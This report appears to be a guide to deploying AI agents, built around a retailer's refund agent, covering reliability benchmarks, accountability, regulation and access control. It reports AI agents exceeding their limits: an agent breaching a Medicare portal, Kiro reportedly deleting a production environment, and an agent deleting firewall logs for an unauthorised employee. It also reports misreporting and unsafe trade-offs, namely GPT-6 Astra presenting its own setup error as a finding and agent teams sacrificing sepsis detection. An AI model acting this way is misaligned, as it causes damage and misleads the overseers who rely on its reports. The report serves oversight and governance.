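| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 runs) |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% (20 runs) |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% (8 runs) |
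| *FinancialAuditBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% (8 runs) |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% (3 runs) |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% (4 runs) |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% (4 runs) |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks and numbers of runs differ. The drop is smallest where models are already close to perfect.

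### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University define consistency as only one part of reliability. They looked at how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial machinery, found four recurring concerns, and turned these into twelve metrics for agents.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and need similar time and money |
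| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher on successes than on failures, and a Brier score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service, including refunds, cancellations and booking changes. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

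The researchers ran each model on every task five times, with its randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. They also tried five rewordings of each task, made some tool calls fail, and changed the names and formats of data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used an older model, GPT-4o, to check the records of each run for rule violations.

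Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to approach a task. The amount of computing an agent used also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA, so costs are harder for deployers to predict.

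Most models coped well with failed tools and changed formats. They were more sensitive to changes in wording, although the newest models did modestly better. For example, an agent might handle "cancel my subscription" correctly but not "end my plan". This is a problem for the retailer because its staff can standardise their own instructions but not what customers write.

The good results when tools failed may partly reflect an easy test. The researchers set 20 percent of calls to fail, but in their published pseudocode the test software automatically retries a failed call up to three times. At the retry success rates given there, only about 2 percent of calls would have returned an error to the agent.

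Recent models were much better at matching their confidence to their overall success rate, a property called calibration. Discrimination, the separate skill of telling good answers from bad ones, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. If the refund agent reported 90 percent confidence on every case and was right 90 percent of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help a clerk find the cases that need attention. It would still score 0.91 out of 1 on the study's version of the Brier score, the only predictability metric in the overall average.

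Recent models also broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. On τ-bench, every model's most common violation was a wrong amount of money, such as an incorrect charge or refund. The retailer uses its agent for similar work, though an agent with a fixed calculator for refund amounts might do better than these models did.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because a rare disaster would barely change an average. An agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1 percent would still score excellently. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement, so that good scores elsewhere cannot offset unsafe behavior.

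Even their separate safety score can fail to distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. It is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4 percent of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1 percent. At the retailer's volume, the first agent would commit 400 low-severity violations a week and the second 100 high-severity ones, so the retailer should look at frequency and severity separately.

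Over the two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than others, but their accuracy had also improved more than their reliability.

Some of this slow progress may be due to how the score is calculated. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so they had little room to improve. The score also penalises an agent for taking a different route to the same correct result, which may matter to an auditor but not to a customer waiting for a refund. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective and that running the same models with different software around them could give different results.

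The sample is also small for judging rare harms. On τ-bench, each model had 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks. Even if none contained a severe violation, the upper bound on the rate of such violations would be about 2.3 percent, and higher if repeated runs of a task tend to fail together. The finding that different parts of reliability improved at different speeds is more solid, and it means that a deployer cannot infer all of them from accuracy.

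### How models did on Epoch AI's own work

Most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to mark, and these can differ from the work a deployer needs done. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own staff's tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

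Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements when graded by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The researchers still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work had an employee submitted it. A person would have to find and fix the mistakes, which uses up some of the time saved.

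An agent can fail to notice that many failures have the same cause. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Similarly, if the refund agent lost its connection to the order database, it might report that hundreds of customers had no orders.

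In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. Even the best benchmark scores available therefore did not guarantee work that Epoch would accept.

Epoch's work is more open-ended than most refund requests, and models did better on its clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis. By October, Epoch had dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. That success rate is good enough when a colleague can see a bad chart and ask for another, but the retailer would need a higher one before letting an agent send money unchecked.

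### Will better models close the gap?

Hong and colleagues expect that as models improve, they will meet the full standard on more tasks and people will hand those tasks over to them. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He writes that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts. This is an experienced user's impression from early access, but it fits the rapid rise in test scores.

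There is also a mathematical reason to expect better models to be more consistent. An agent that always succeeds is always consistent, and the lowest possible score for outcome consistency rises as accuracy approaches 100 percent. An agent with average accuracy of 90 percent scores at least 0.64, which is the erratic agent's score, and an agent with 99 percent scores at least 0.96.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would solve the problem but think it is too far off to rely on. They note that models still fall well short of it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Until agents reach perfect accuracy, two with the same accuracy may need very different handling, as the erratic and steady agents do.

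Their newest model dates from May 2026, and some later results support the optimists. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the single-run score rose from 85.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 to 93.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. A stricter score, which requires repeated success across whole families of tasks, rose from 49.7 to 73.7 percent, so reliability by that measure improved faster than accuracy. Part of this is arithmetic, because a score that requires many successes in a row climbs steeply near the top. If the erratic agent improved from 90 to 95 percent on every task, its chance of eight straight successes would rise from 43 to 66 percent. Eight customers with the same broken lamp would still benefit, because the agent would be more likely to handle all their requests correctly.

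*One Success Isn't Reliability* reports a similar change between older and newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32 percent on single runs and about half that when all 20 runs had to succeed. Claude Opus 5 had a much higher single-run score and kept more than 70 percent of it across 20 runs. On *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long chains of dependent requests to other software, leading models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower when all five runs had to succeed than on a single run. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 26.3 points lower. The leading models' results suggest that long tasks don't inevitably make agents unreliable.

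Other late results are less encouraging, such as GPT-6 Astra's drop from 44 to 13 percent on *FinancialAuditBench*. On *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents that program inside a game engine, the success rate was about 31 points lower when agents had to succeed on all five runs than when they had to succeed on at least one. The gap would be smaller if measured from the single-run success rate, because with five tries a single lucky attempt is enough to count as success. Still, models ranked similarly on consistency and single-run success, so the more accurate models on this test were usually also more dependable.

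The evidence suggests that reliability lags behind accuracy only with some models and tasks. The newest models are both accurate and consistent on some kinds of work, which may soon include ordinary refund requests with a written policy and a limited set of outcomes. The retailer has less reason to expect this for disputes, suspected fraud and messages whose meaning depends on facts missing from its records. A better model can detect that two addresses conflict, but it may have no way to determine which one is current.

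A deployer may also run a model below its best setting. Many models let users set how much reasoning they do before answering, and less reasoning usually costs less. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent on single runs at its highest setting and 94.9 percent at its lowest, a drop that a manager might accept to cut costs. On the stricter score for families of tasks, it dropped from 92.4 to 74.3 percent. If the retailer piloted the agent at the highest setting and then lowered it to afford 10,000 cases a week, the pilot results would no longer show how well the agent performs in daily use.

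How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how its output is used. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time but fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, yet be unacceptable when it acts alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from pilot to production. If the retailer required 99 percent accuracy, the agent could still make 100 errors a week, so the retailer would also have to decide how many of those could involve paying the wrong person.

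## Who answers for what an agent does?

During the pilot, the retailer never had to decide who was responsible for a refund, because a clerk approved every draft and the developers were nearby. In production, each payment may depend on five parties: the maker of the model, the vendor of the product built on it, the team that deployed the agent, the owner of the payment system and the user who made the request.

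### One wrong refund

Suppose a woman asks for a refund on behalf of her mother, whose $60 lamp arrived broken. She gives her mother's name but no order number. The agent finds the order and looks for a card to refund. Two customer records have the mother's name, and the agent picks the wrong one and sends $60 to a stranger.

The retailer investigates and finds that the model's maker had released a new version. When two records match, the new version tends to pick the likelier one, where the old version would have asked. The vendor had moved all its customers to the new version without telling them. The retailer's own team had told the agent to settle requests in a single reply whenever it could. The finance department, which owns the payment system, had let the agent send money to any card on file. The daughter could also have looked up the order number.

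If any of the five had acted differently, the money might have gone to the right person. Yet each can defend what it did. For example, many of the vendor's customers want new models quickly, and finance gives clerks the same freedom to refund any card on file. People are then tempted to blame whoever was closest to the mistake, as Amazon did when it attributed an outage involving its own AI coding tool to "user error".

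The party best placed to fix an error may have done little wrong. If finance allowed refunds only to the card that paid for the order, no version of the model could make this mistake. But finance has no reason to change its rule until someone traces the error and asks. So even when five parties cause an error, one person has to be responsible for finding the causes and getting them fixed.

Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework, which IMDA published in May 2026 and updated on 5 June, describes a similar chain of model developers, platform providers, system providers, tool providers, deployers and end users. One firm can have several of these roles. If the retailer had built the agent itself, it would be both system provider and deployer. IMDA holds that the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee the agent remain accountable for what it does, however long the chain is.

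IMDA advises deployers to specify in their contracts each supplier's obligations on security, performance and data protection. They should also ask suppliers for records of the agent's tool calls. Where a supplier cannot provide enough control or information, IMDA suggests that the deployer build its own agent or give the supplier's agent less to do. A clause requiring notice of new model versions would have helped the retailer and might also help it recover money from the vendor, but the customer would still turn to the retailer for her refund.

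### The deployer's legal position

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is a well-known early decision on this point. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It answered that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but the same answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt paid full fare, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

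Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

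The decision carries limited weight. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court. Air Canada also did not explain why it should escape liability for its chatbot, and it relied on contract terms that it never produced. A company with clearer terms and a stronger argument might do better. Still, Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from older law on automated tools that follow a fixed program. If companies already answer for those tools, it is hard to see why they should escape liability by choosing less predictable ones.

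Moffatt's case was about a false statement, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. When an agent takes an action, the customer may not need to prove any of this. The mother in the lamp example, who did not rely on anything the agent told her, complains that the retailer still owes her $60. A payment to a stranger would not normally settle that debt.

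Responsibility is less clear when an agent promises a refund that the retailer's policy forbids, or when a customer obtains such a refund through prompt injection. *Moffatt* does not settle whether the retailer must honour the promise, whether it can reclaim the refund obtained through prompt injection, or how a deployer and a vendor should share a loss. The answers will depend on contracts and local law.

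The European Union's AI Act also gives deployers duties of their own. The EU has postponed the most demanding ones, which apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, sets the current dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty to support AI literacy among staff (softened in July 2026), and bans on certain uses of AI |
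| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The refund agent is probably not high-risk. The National Law Review's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The agent would come closer to being high-risk if it also decided which customers could buy on credit, or if managers used its records to assess the clerks.

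Some duties still apply to the retailer if it operates in the EU. It must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with the agent, though it no longer has to ensure that their literacy is sufficient. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the postponement did not cover the transparency duties. One of these requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This duty would probably fall to the retailer if it built its own agent. National authorities also gained their enforcement powers in August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that in practice enforcement depends on whether each country has set up its authority. Data protection law applies separately.

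The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk under the AI Act, they must suspend its use and promptly tell the provider and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately. When a stand-alone high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about people, deployers must tell those people that it is being used. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority".

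A system already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities have a 2030 deadline regardless. This exemption may not last long for agents, because vendors often replace models and deployers often add tools. A deployer outside the high-risk rules could still use Article 26 as a checklist, since after a wrong payment it would also need to know who was watching and who could have stopped it.

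### Ownership inside the organisation

The law can make the retailer answerable to a customer, but the retailer still has to decide who inside the company is responsible for what its agents do. A workable arrangement consists of an accountable owner for each agent, an owner for each connected system, a register of agents, a rule for changes and a log of actions.

The accountable owner is a named person who answers for what the agent does and can change or stop it. For the refund agent, this might be the head of customer service, who understands the returns policy and hears the complaints. A developer could fix faults faster but has less say over how the company treats its customers.

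Assigning an agent an owner doesn't work if that person has no real authority over it. Suppose the head of customer service learns at midnight that the agent is paying the wrong people, but only the IT department can cut off its access and nobody there answers until six. The agent would handle hundreds more cases in the meantime. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often mistake an organisation chart for oversight. Better evidence would include who can decide, what triggers an intervention and where problems are escalated. The retailer can test the owner's authority by asking them to stop the agent on an ordinary day, without help. It also needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and a promise that nobody will penalise the owner for a cautious stop that proves unnecessary.

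A single owner could become a scapegoat for faults in a model she cannot inspect, which is one reason to separate ownership from blame. The owner's job is to find out what happened and get it fixed, which she can only do if the other parties have to give her information. Sharing ownership among several managers makes it easier for each to assume that another is dealing with the problem, even though it seems fairer.

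Each connected system also needs its own owner. Finance should decide what the agent may do in the payment system, because it knows which payments it can reverse and which rules apply to them. An example from IMDA divides responsibilities among senior decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. The owner of an affected system does not clearly belong to any of these groups, so a company that copied the example could leave finance out. System owners are also often left out when an agent gains new powers. The owner of the order database may have approved six weeks of read-only access, and may never hear that the agent now runs permanently and pays customers.

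A register prevents what IMDA calls "agent sprawl", where employees create agents that nobody tracks centrally. IMDA recommends issuing every agent's identity and permissions from one central system, and tying each identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. This is useful for tracking, but the register should also name a person for each agent, because a supervising agent cannot be held accountable and staff need to know whom to call about an urgent problem at any hour.

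| Field | Entry for the refund agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Accountable owner | Head of customer service, with the duty manager as deputy at night |
| Purpose | Settling refund requests, except suspected fraud |
| Connected systems | Orders, payments, customer records and email, each with its owner |
| Version | Current model, instructions and tools, with the date of each change |
| Who may change it | Instructions: the deploying team, with the owner's approval. Permissions: the owner of the affected system |
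| Outside contacts | The vendor and the payment company |
| Expiry | The date when access ends unless the owner renews it |

A real entry would name people, and registers go wrong when those names go out of date. The project team moves on, the owner changes jobs, and the agent keeps running under the name of someone who has forgotten about it. The expiry date helps because a forgotten agent eventually loses its access. The retailer could also link the register to its staff records, so that nobody can leave a post without handing over their agents.

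The rule for changes covers who may edit the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, and what checks come first. IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refined instructions, and a full review for material ones, such as a new model or more autonomy. In the lamp example, the instruction to settle requests in a single reply was one sentence long and could easily have passed as minor. But it gave the agent more autonomy by making it less likely to ask a question before paying. The retailer should therefore sort changes by what they could make the agent do, however small the edit. The rule should also cover the vendor as well as the retailer's own staff, since the vendor changed the model in this example.

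The log should link each action to the agent, its version and the person it acted for. For the lamp refund, it would record the $60 payment, the model and instruction versions, both matching customer records, which one the agent chose, and that the daughter was writing for her mother. The retailer could then search for other cases since the update where the agent found two matching records. It could also run the same request several times on the old and new versions to see whether the update had made the error more likely.

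If an agent logs in to the payment system with the same account as the clerks, finance sees only that "refunds" sent the money and cannot tell whether the agent or a clerk did it. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and recording whether it acted independently or for a particular person. It acknowledges that existing identity systems work poorly when an agent serves several people with different permissions or creates other agents to help it. It also wants companies to protect logs from deletion. IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so even a complete log may not show why the agent chose the wrong record.

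PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, gives an example of such a division in a case study for IMDA's framework. Its system uses three agents to draft research and analysis for internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for whether the system serves a proper purpose and has suitable human oversight. A technology risk team advises on risks and controls. The unit that built the system maintains it, watches for changes to the model and manages updates, so that users do not have to. Subject specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

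Most of this structure could work for the refund agent, but not the last step. PwC's agents only write drafts for experts, as the refund agent did for the clerk in its pilot. The case study also describes the use case owner as responsible but doesn't mention a power to stop the system, which a refund agent's owner would need.

In another case study, MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, restricts agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's products by default. Each vendor has tested its agent there, but perhaps not on actions that cross into other companies' systems. The restriction should make responsibility easier to trace, since fewer parties can have contributed to any one error.

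### When several agents share the work

The retailer may eventually divide its refund process among several agents, with one identifying the customer, another calculating the amount and a third making the payment. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks refunds above a set amount. This kind of conflict is visible, but a failure is harder to notice when every agent does its own part and none checks the overall result.

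*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, a single agent or a team of nine built a tool to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one manager and eight programmers, each of whom worked on a separate part of the tool. The tool was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The researchers deliberately made it impossible to meet both goals: even a perfect tool would have cost $1,480 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

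Teams tended to sacrifice safety more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, tools built by teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than tools built by one agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and five points or less with two less capable models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, which involved building a news recommender that balanced readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

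The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of why people in groups fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished tool, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they found it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the average difference between single agents and teams fell from 24 points to four.

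They then tried several remedies. Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, or requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager, did not reliably help either. Making one programmer the safety lead, with power to change any part of the tool, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, though results were uneven for two of the five models. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points and gave the most reliable results.

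This supports giving one party both responsibility and power, but the safety lead was another AI agent, so the study did not test human ownership. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap in the news task. They had a Claude model label the agents' behaviour and told it how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels even though they instructed it not to let this happen. The lesson for the retailer is to have one agent check the whole refund, including whether the payee matches the order, and to give it the power to block the payment. The human owner would still answer for the result.

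### Telling the people affected

Someone also has to tell the people affected by an error. A 2026 breach in Australia shows how long this can take. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

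OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. It did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's main cyber security and AI safety bodies learned of the breach nine days after the email.

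Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also said that the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). If it had, the delay would have left patients unable to protect themselves for three months.

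OpenAI both made and ran this agent, so it had no vendor or deployer to wait for. Clear responsibility was evidently not enough to get a prompt warning to the right person. The retailer would need to decide in advance who sends the warning, how soon and to whom. After the lamp refund, the mother needs to know why her money has not arrived, and finance needs to correct its accounts. If the retailer took 83 days to tell them, the agent would handle nearly 120,000 more cases in that time. IMDA recommends giving users a human contact for when an agent malfunctions, which would let the mother report the missing refund, though the stranger who received an unexpected $60 may be less likely to call.

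## Which systems should an agent be able to reach, and on whose authority?

The refund agent's request to send $60 should pass two checks before the payment system acts on it. Authentication establishes who is making the request, usually through a credential such as a password or a digital key. Authorisation determines what that party may do. The payment system might authenticate the refund agent but still block it from paying a supplier.

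These checks mattered little while the agent could only read one database, but in production a mistake about its identity or permissions can cost money or expose private details.

### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest way to give an agent access is to lend it a person's account. A clerk gives the agent her password, or runs it on her own computer while she is signed in, and it can then do whatever she can. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments about agent identity, describes both practices as common and calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts". The logs record everything the agent does under the clerk's name. The agent also gets rights it doesn't need, since a clerk who handles refunds may also be able to issue vouchers and look up any customer.

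Alternatively, the retailer can give the agent its own identity, with its own credential and rights. Finance can then cut off the agent's access without locking anyone else out. But those rights have to cover every refund the agent might handle, so in any single case it has far more rights than it needs and could refund the wrong order.

The retailer can reduce this excess by delegating authority for one task at a time. Suppose a customer enters her order number and a code that the retailer sends to the email address on the order. Ordinary software checks both and opens a case. An authorisation service then issues the agent a token, which is a temporary digital pass. For ten minutes, the token lets the agent read that one order and refund the original card up to the price paid. The agent attaches the token to each tool call, and the payment system rejects any call that the token does not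 cover.

The agent in this example acts on two parties' authority. The customer can let it look at her own order, but only the retailer can let it spend the retailer's money. The log should therefore link the payment to the customer's case and to the rule under which finance allowed it.

| | Borrowed account | Own identity | Authority for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | The log shows the clerk, whoever acted | The log shows the agent, but perhaps not for whom it acted | The log shows the agent, the case and the source of its authority |
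| Excess permission | Everything the clerk can do | Everything that any refund might need | Little beyond what this refund needs |
| Effort | Minutes | An account in each system, with rights agreed with its owner | The same, plus an authorisation service and systems that can check tokens |

Delegation works only if the agent also has its own identity, because otherwise the token could belong to anyone. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for issuing tokens with limited rights, and SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity. NIST considers both a sound starting point for agents inside a company. Standards for longer chains of delegation are less mature. If the refund agent passes part of a case to a second agent, the second should receive fewer rights than the first. A specification called Transaction Tokens is one attempt to carry such limits from one program to the next.

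### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI coding agent had caused it, and Amazon blamed misconfigured access.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The tools had the same permissions as the person operating them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required.

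Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or with manual work. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

| Disputed point | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Misconfigured access, with the AI tool's involvement a coincidence |
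| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Approval | No second person had to approve the change | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Other incidents | A second outage, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

Both sides agree that the December interruption affected Cost Explorer and that an AI tool was in use. Amazon adds that the interruption was limited to one region and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, but The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

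TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon also denied that there was a second event, but according to The Decoder, it had earlier said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". The denial therefore leaves open the possibility that an internal service was affected.

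Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But the role explains only why the deletion was possible, and if Kiro did choose to delete the environment, its judgement was also a cause. A narrower role would have prevented the deletion whoever decided on it, so deployers can learn from the case without settling that argument. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should not generally be able to run commands in production at all. On that view, an engineer's account with that access is already a problem before an agent uses it.

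### Least privilege for the refund agent

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its present task needs, for only as long as it needs them. This is harder with an agent than with fixed automation. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how an organisation can apply least privilege when it cannot fully predict what the agent will have to do. The retailer cannot foresee the agent's steps, but it can partly solve the problem by listing the effects a refund should be able to have and permitting only those.

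| System | What the agent may read | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | The order in the current case | Nothing |
| Payments | Payments for that order | Refund the original means of payment, up to the amount paid |
| Customer records | The name and contact details for that order | Add a note about the return |
| Email | Messages in the current case | Reply to the customer in that case |

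Separating permission to read from permission to write limits the damage from a misunderstanding. With read-only access to account details, the refund agent could not save a new account name even if it mistook a remark about the name for an instruction to change it, as GPT-5 did.

Limiting the agent to the current case protects everyone else's records. It would also have prevented the $60 payment to a stranger, because the agent could not have searched all customers by name and picked one. The daughter would have had to supply an order number and get the code from her mother, or wait for a clerk. Some honest customers will find that annoying, and cases with an expired card will also need a clerk. The retailer has to weigh that inconvenience and the clerks' time against the errors the limit prevents. That comparison does not settle whether the retailer may lawfully use the records at all.

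Short-lived credentials reduce the harm from theft. Many pilots rely on an API key, a fixed string of characters that lets anyone who has it access a service. NIST warns that organisations often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A key that lasts a year would stay valid while the retailer handled 520,000 refund cases. If a thief copies a ten-minute token for one order, the thief can use it only for that order and for at most ten minutes. The retailer can also bind the token to a secret that the agent never sends, so that a copy of the token does not work by itself.

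The payment system should check permission at every call, since circumstances can change after the first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the hypothetical example of a support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, uses the old approvals to reach customer accounts, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

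Checking every call also gives the accountable owner a fast way to stop the agent. If the head of customer service withdraws the agent's authority, the next payment fails. But the authorisation service is another thing that can break. If it does, the agent should stop making payments until the service returns, even though customers will have to wait.

The retailer should review the agent's rights whenever its task changes. If the agent starts to arrange exchanges, it will need the right to create orders, and it should lose that right if it later stops arranging them. Rights that look harmless alone can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read customer records has no easy way to leak them if it cannot send anything outside the company, but giving it email would create one. The owner should therefore check the whole list of rights each time, and the agent should never be able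 to extend its own rights.

### Why teams grant broad access

Older systems often cannot enforce limits this fine. The retailer's order database might have a single account for all outside software, with full rights and no way to restrict a caller to one order. The team would then have to build a gateway, a small program that holds the old account's password and accepts only a few kinds of request. When the agent requests an order, the gateway checks the agent's token and returns only that order. The team would have to write and test the code for each kind of request, get the system owner's agreement, and do similar work for the other systems.

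Newer systems do not remove the problem. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that agents need fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing. According to NIST, broad roles also persist after a company modernises because people accumulate permissions over the years and companies set up the new systems badly.

A pilot team has little reason to do this work. It is under pressure to show a return, and a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working. The team also does not yet know which tool calls the agent will need, and any refused call could spoil a demonstration. While a clerk approves each draft, excess access rarely causes visible harm. Problems start when the same key goes into production because nobody wants to break a working agent.

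The retailer could set the pilot's credentials to expire on the day the pilot ends. It could also log every call the agent makes during the pilot and grant the live agent only the rights those calls used. Because staff chose the pilot cases, the log would miss some legitimate needs, and the live agent would be refused access in those cases. A clerk can handle them while the owner decides whether to widen the agent's rights. Asking an employee to approve each access request on the spot carries a risk that NIST compares to a known attack, in which criminals send so many login prompts that the victim eventually approves one.

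### How someone else can use the agent's rights

An agent with a secure credential can still act for the wrong person. In what security specialists call the confused deputy problem, someone who lacks a permission gets a trusted program to use its own. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an employee outside the IT department asks an agent to install a security patch on all devices and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent uses its own permission to delete the logs, which may be evidence of an attack and which the employee could not have deleted.

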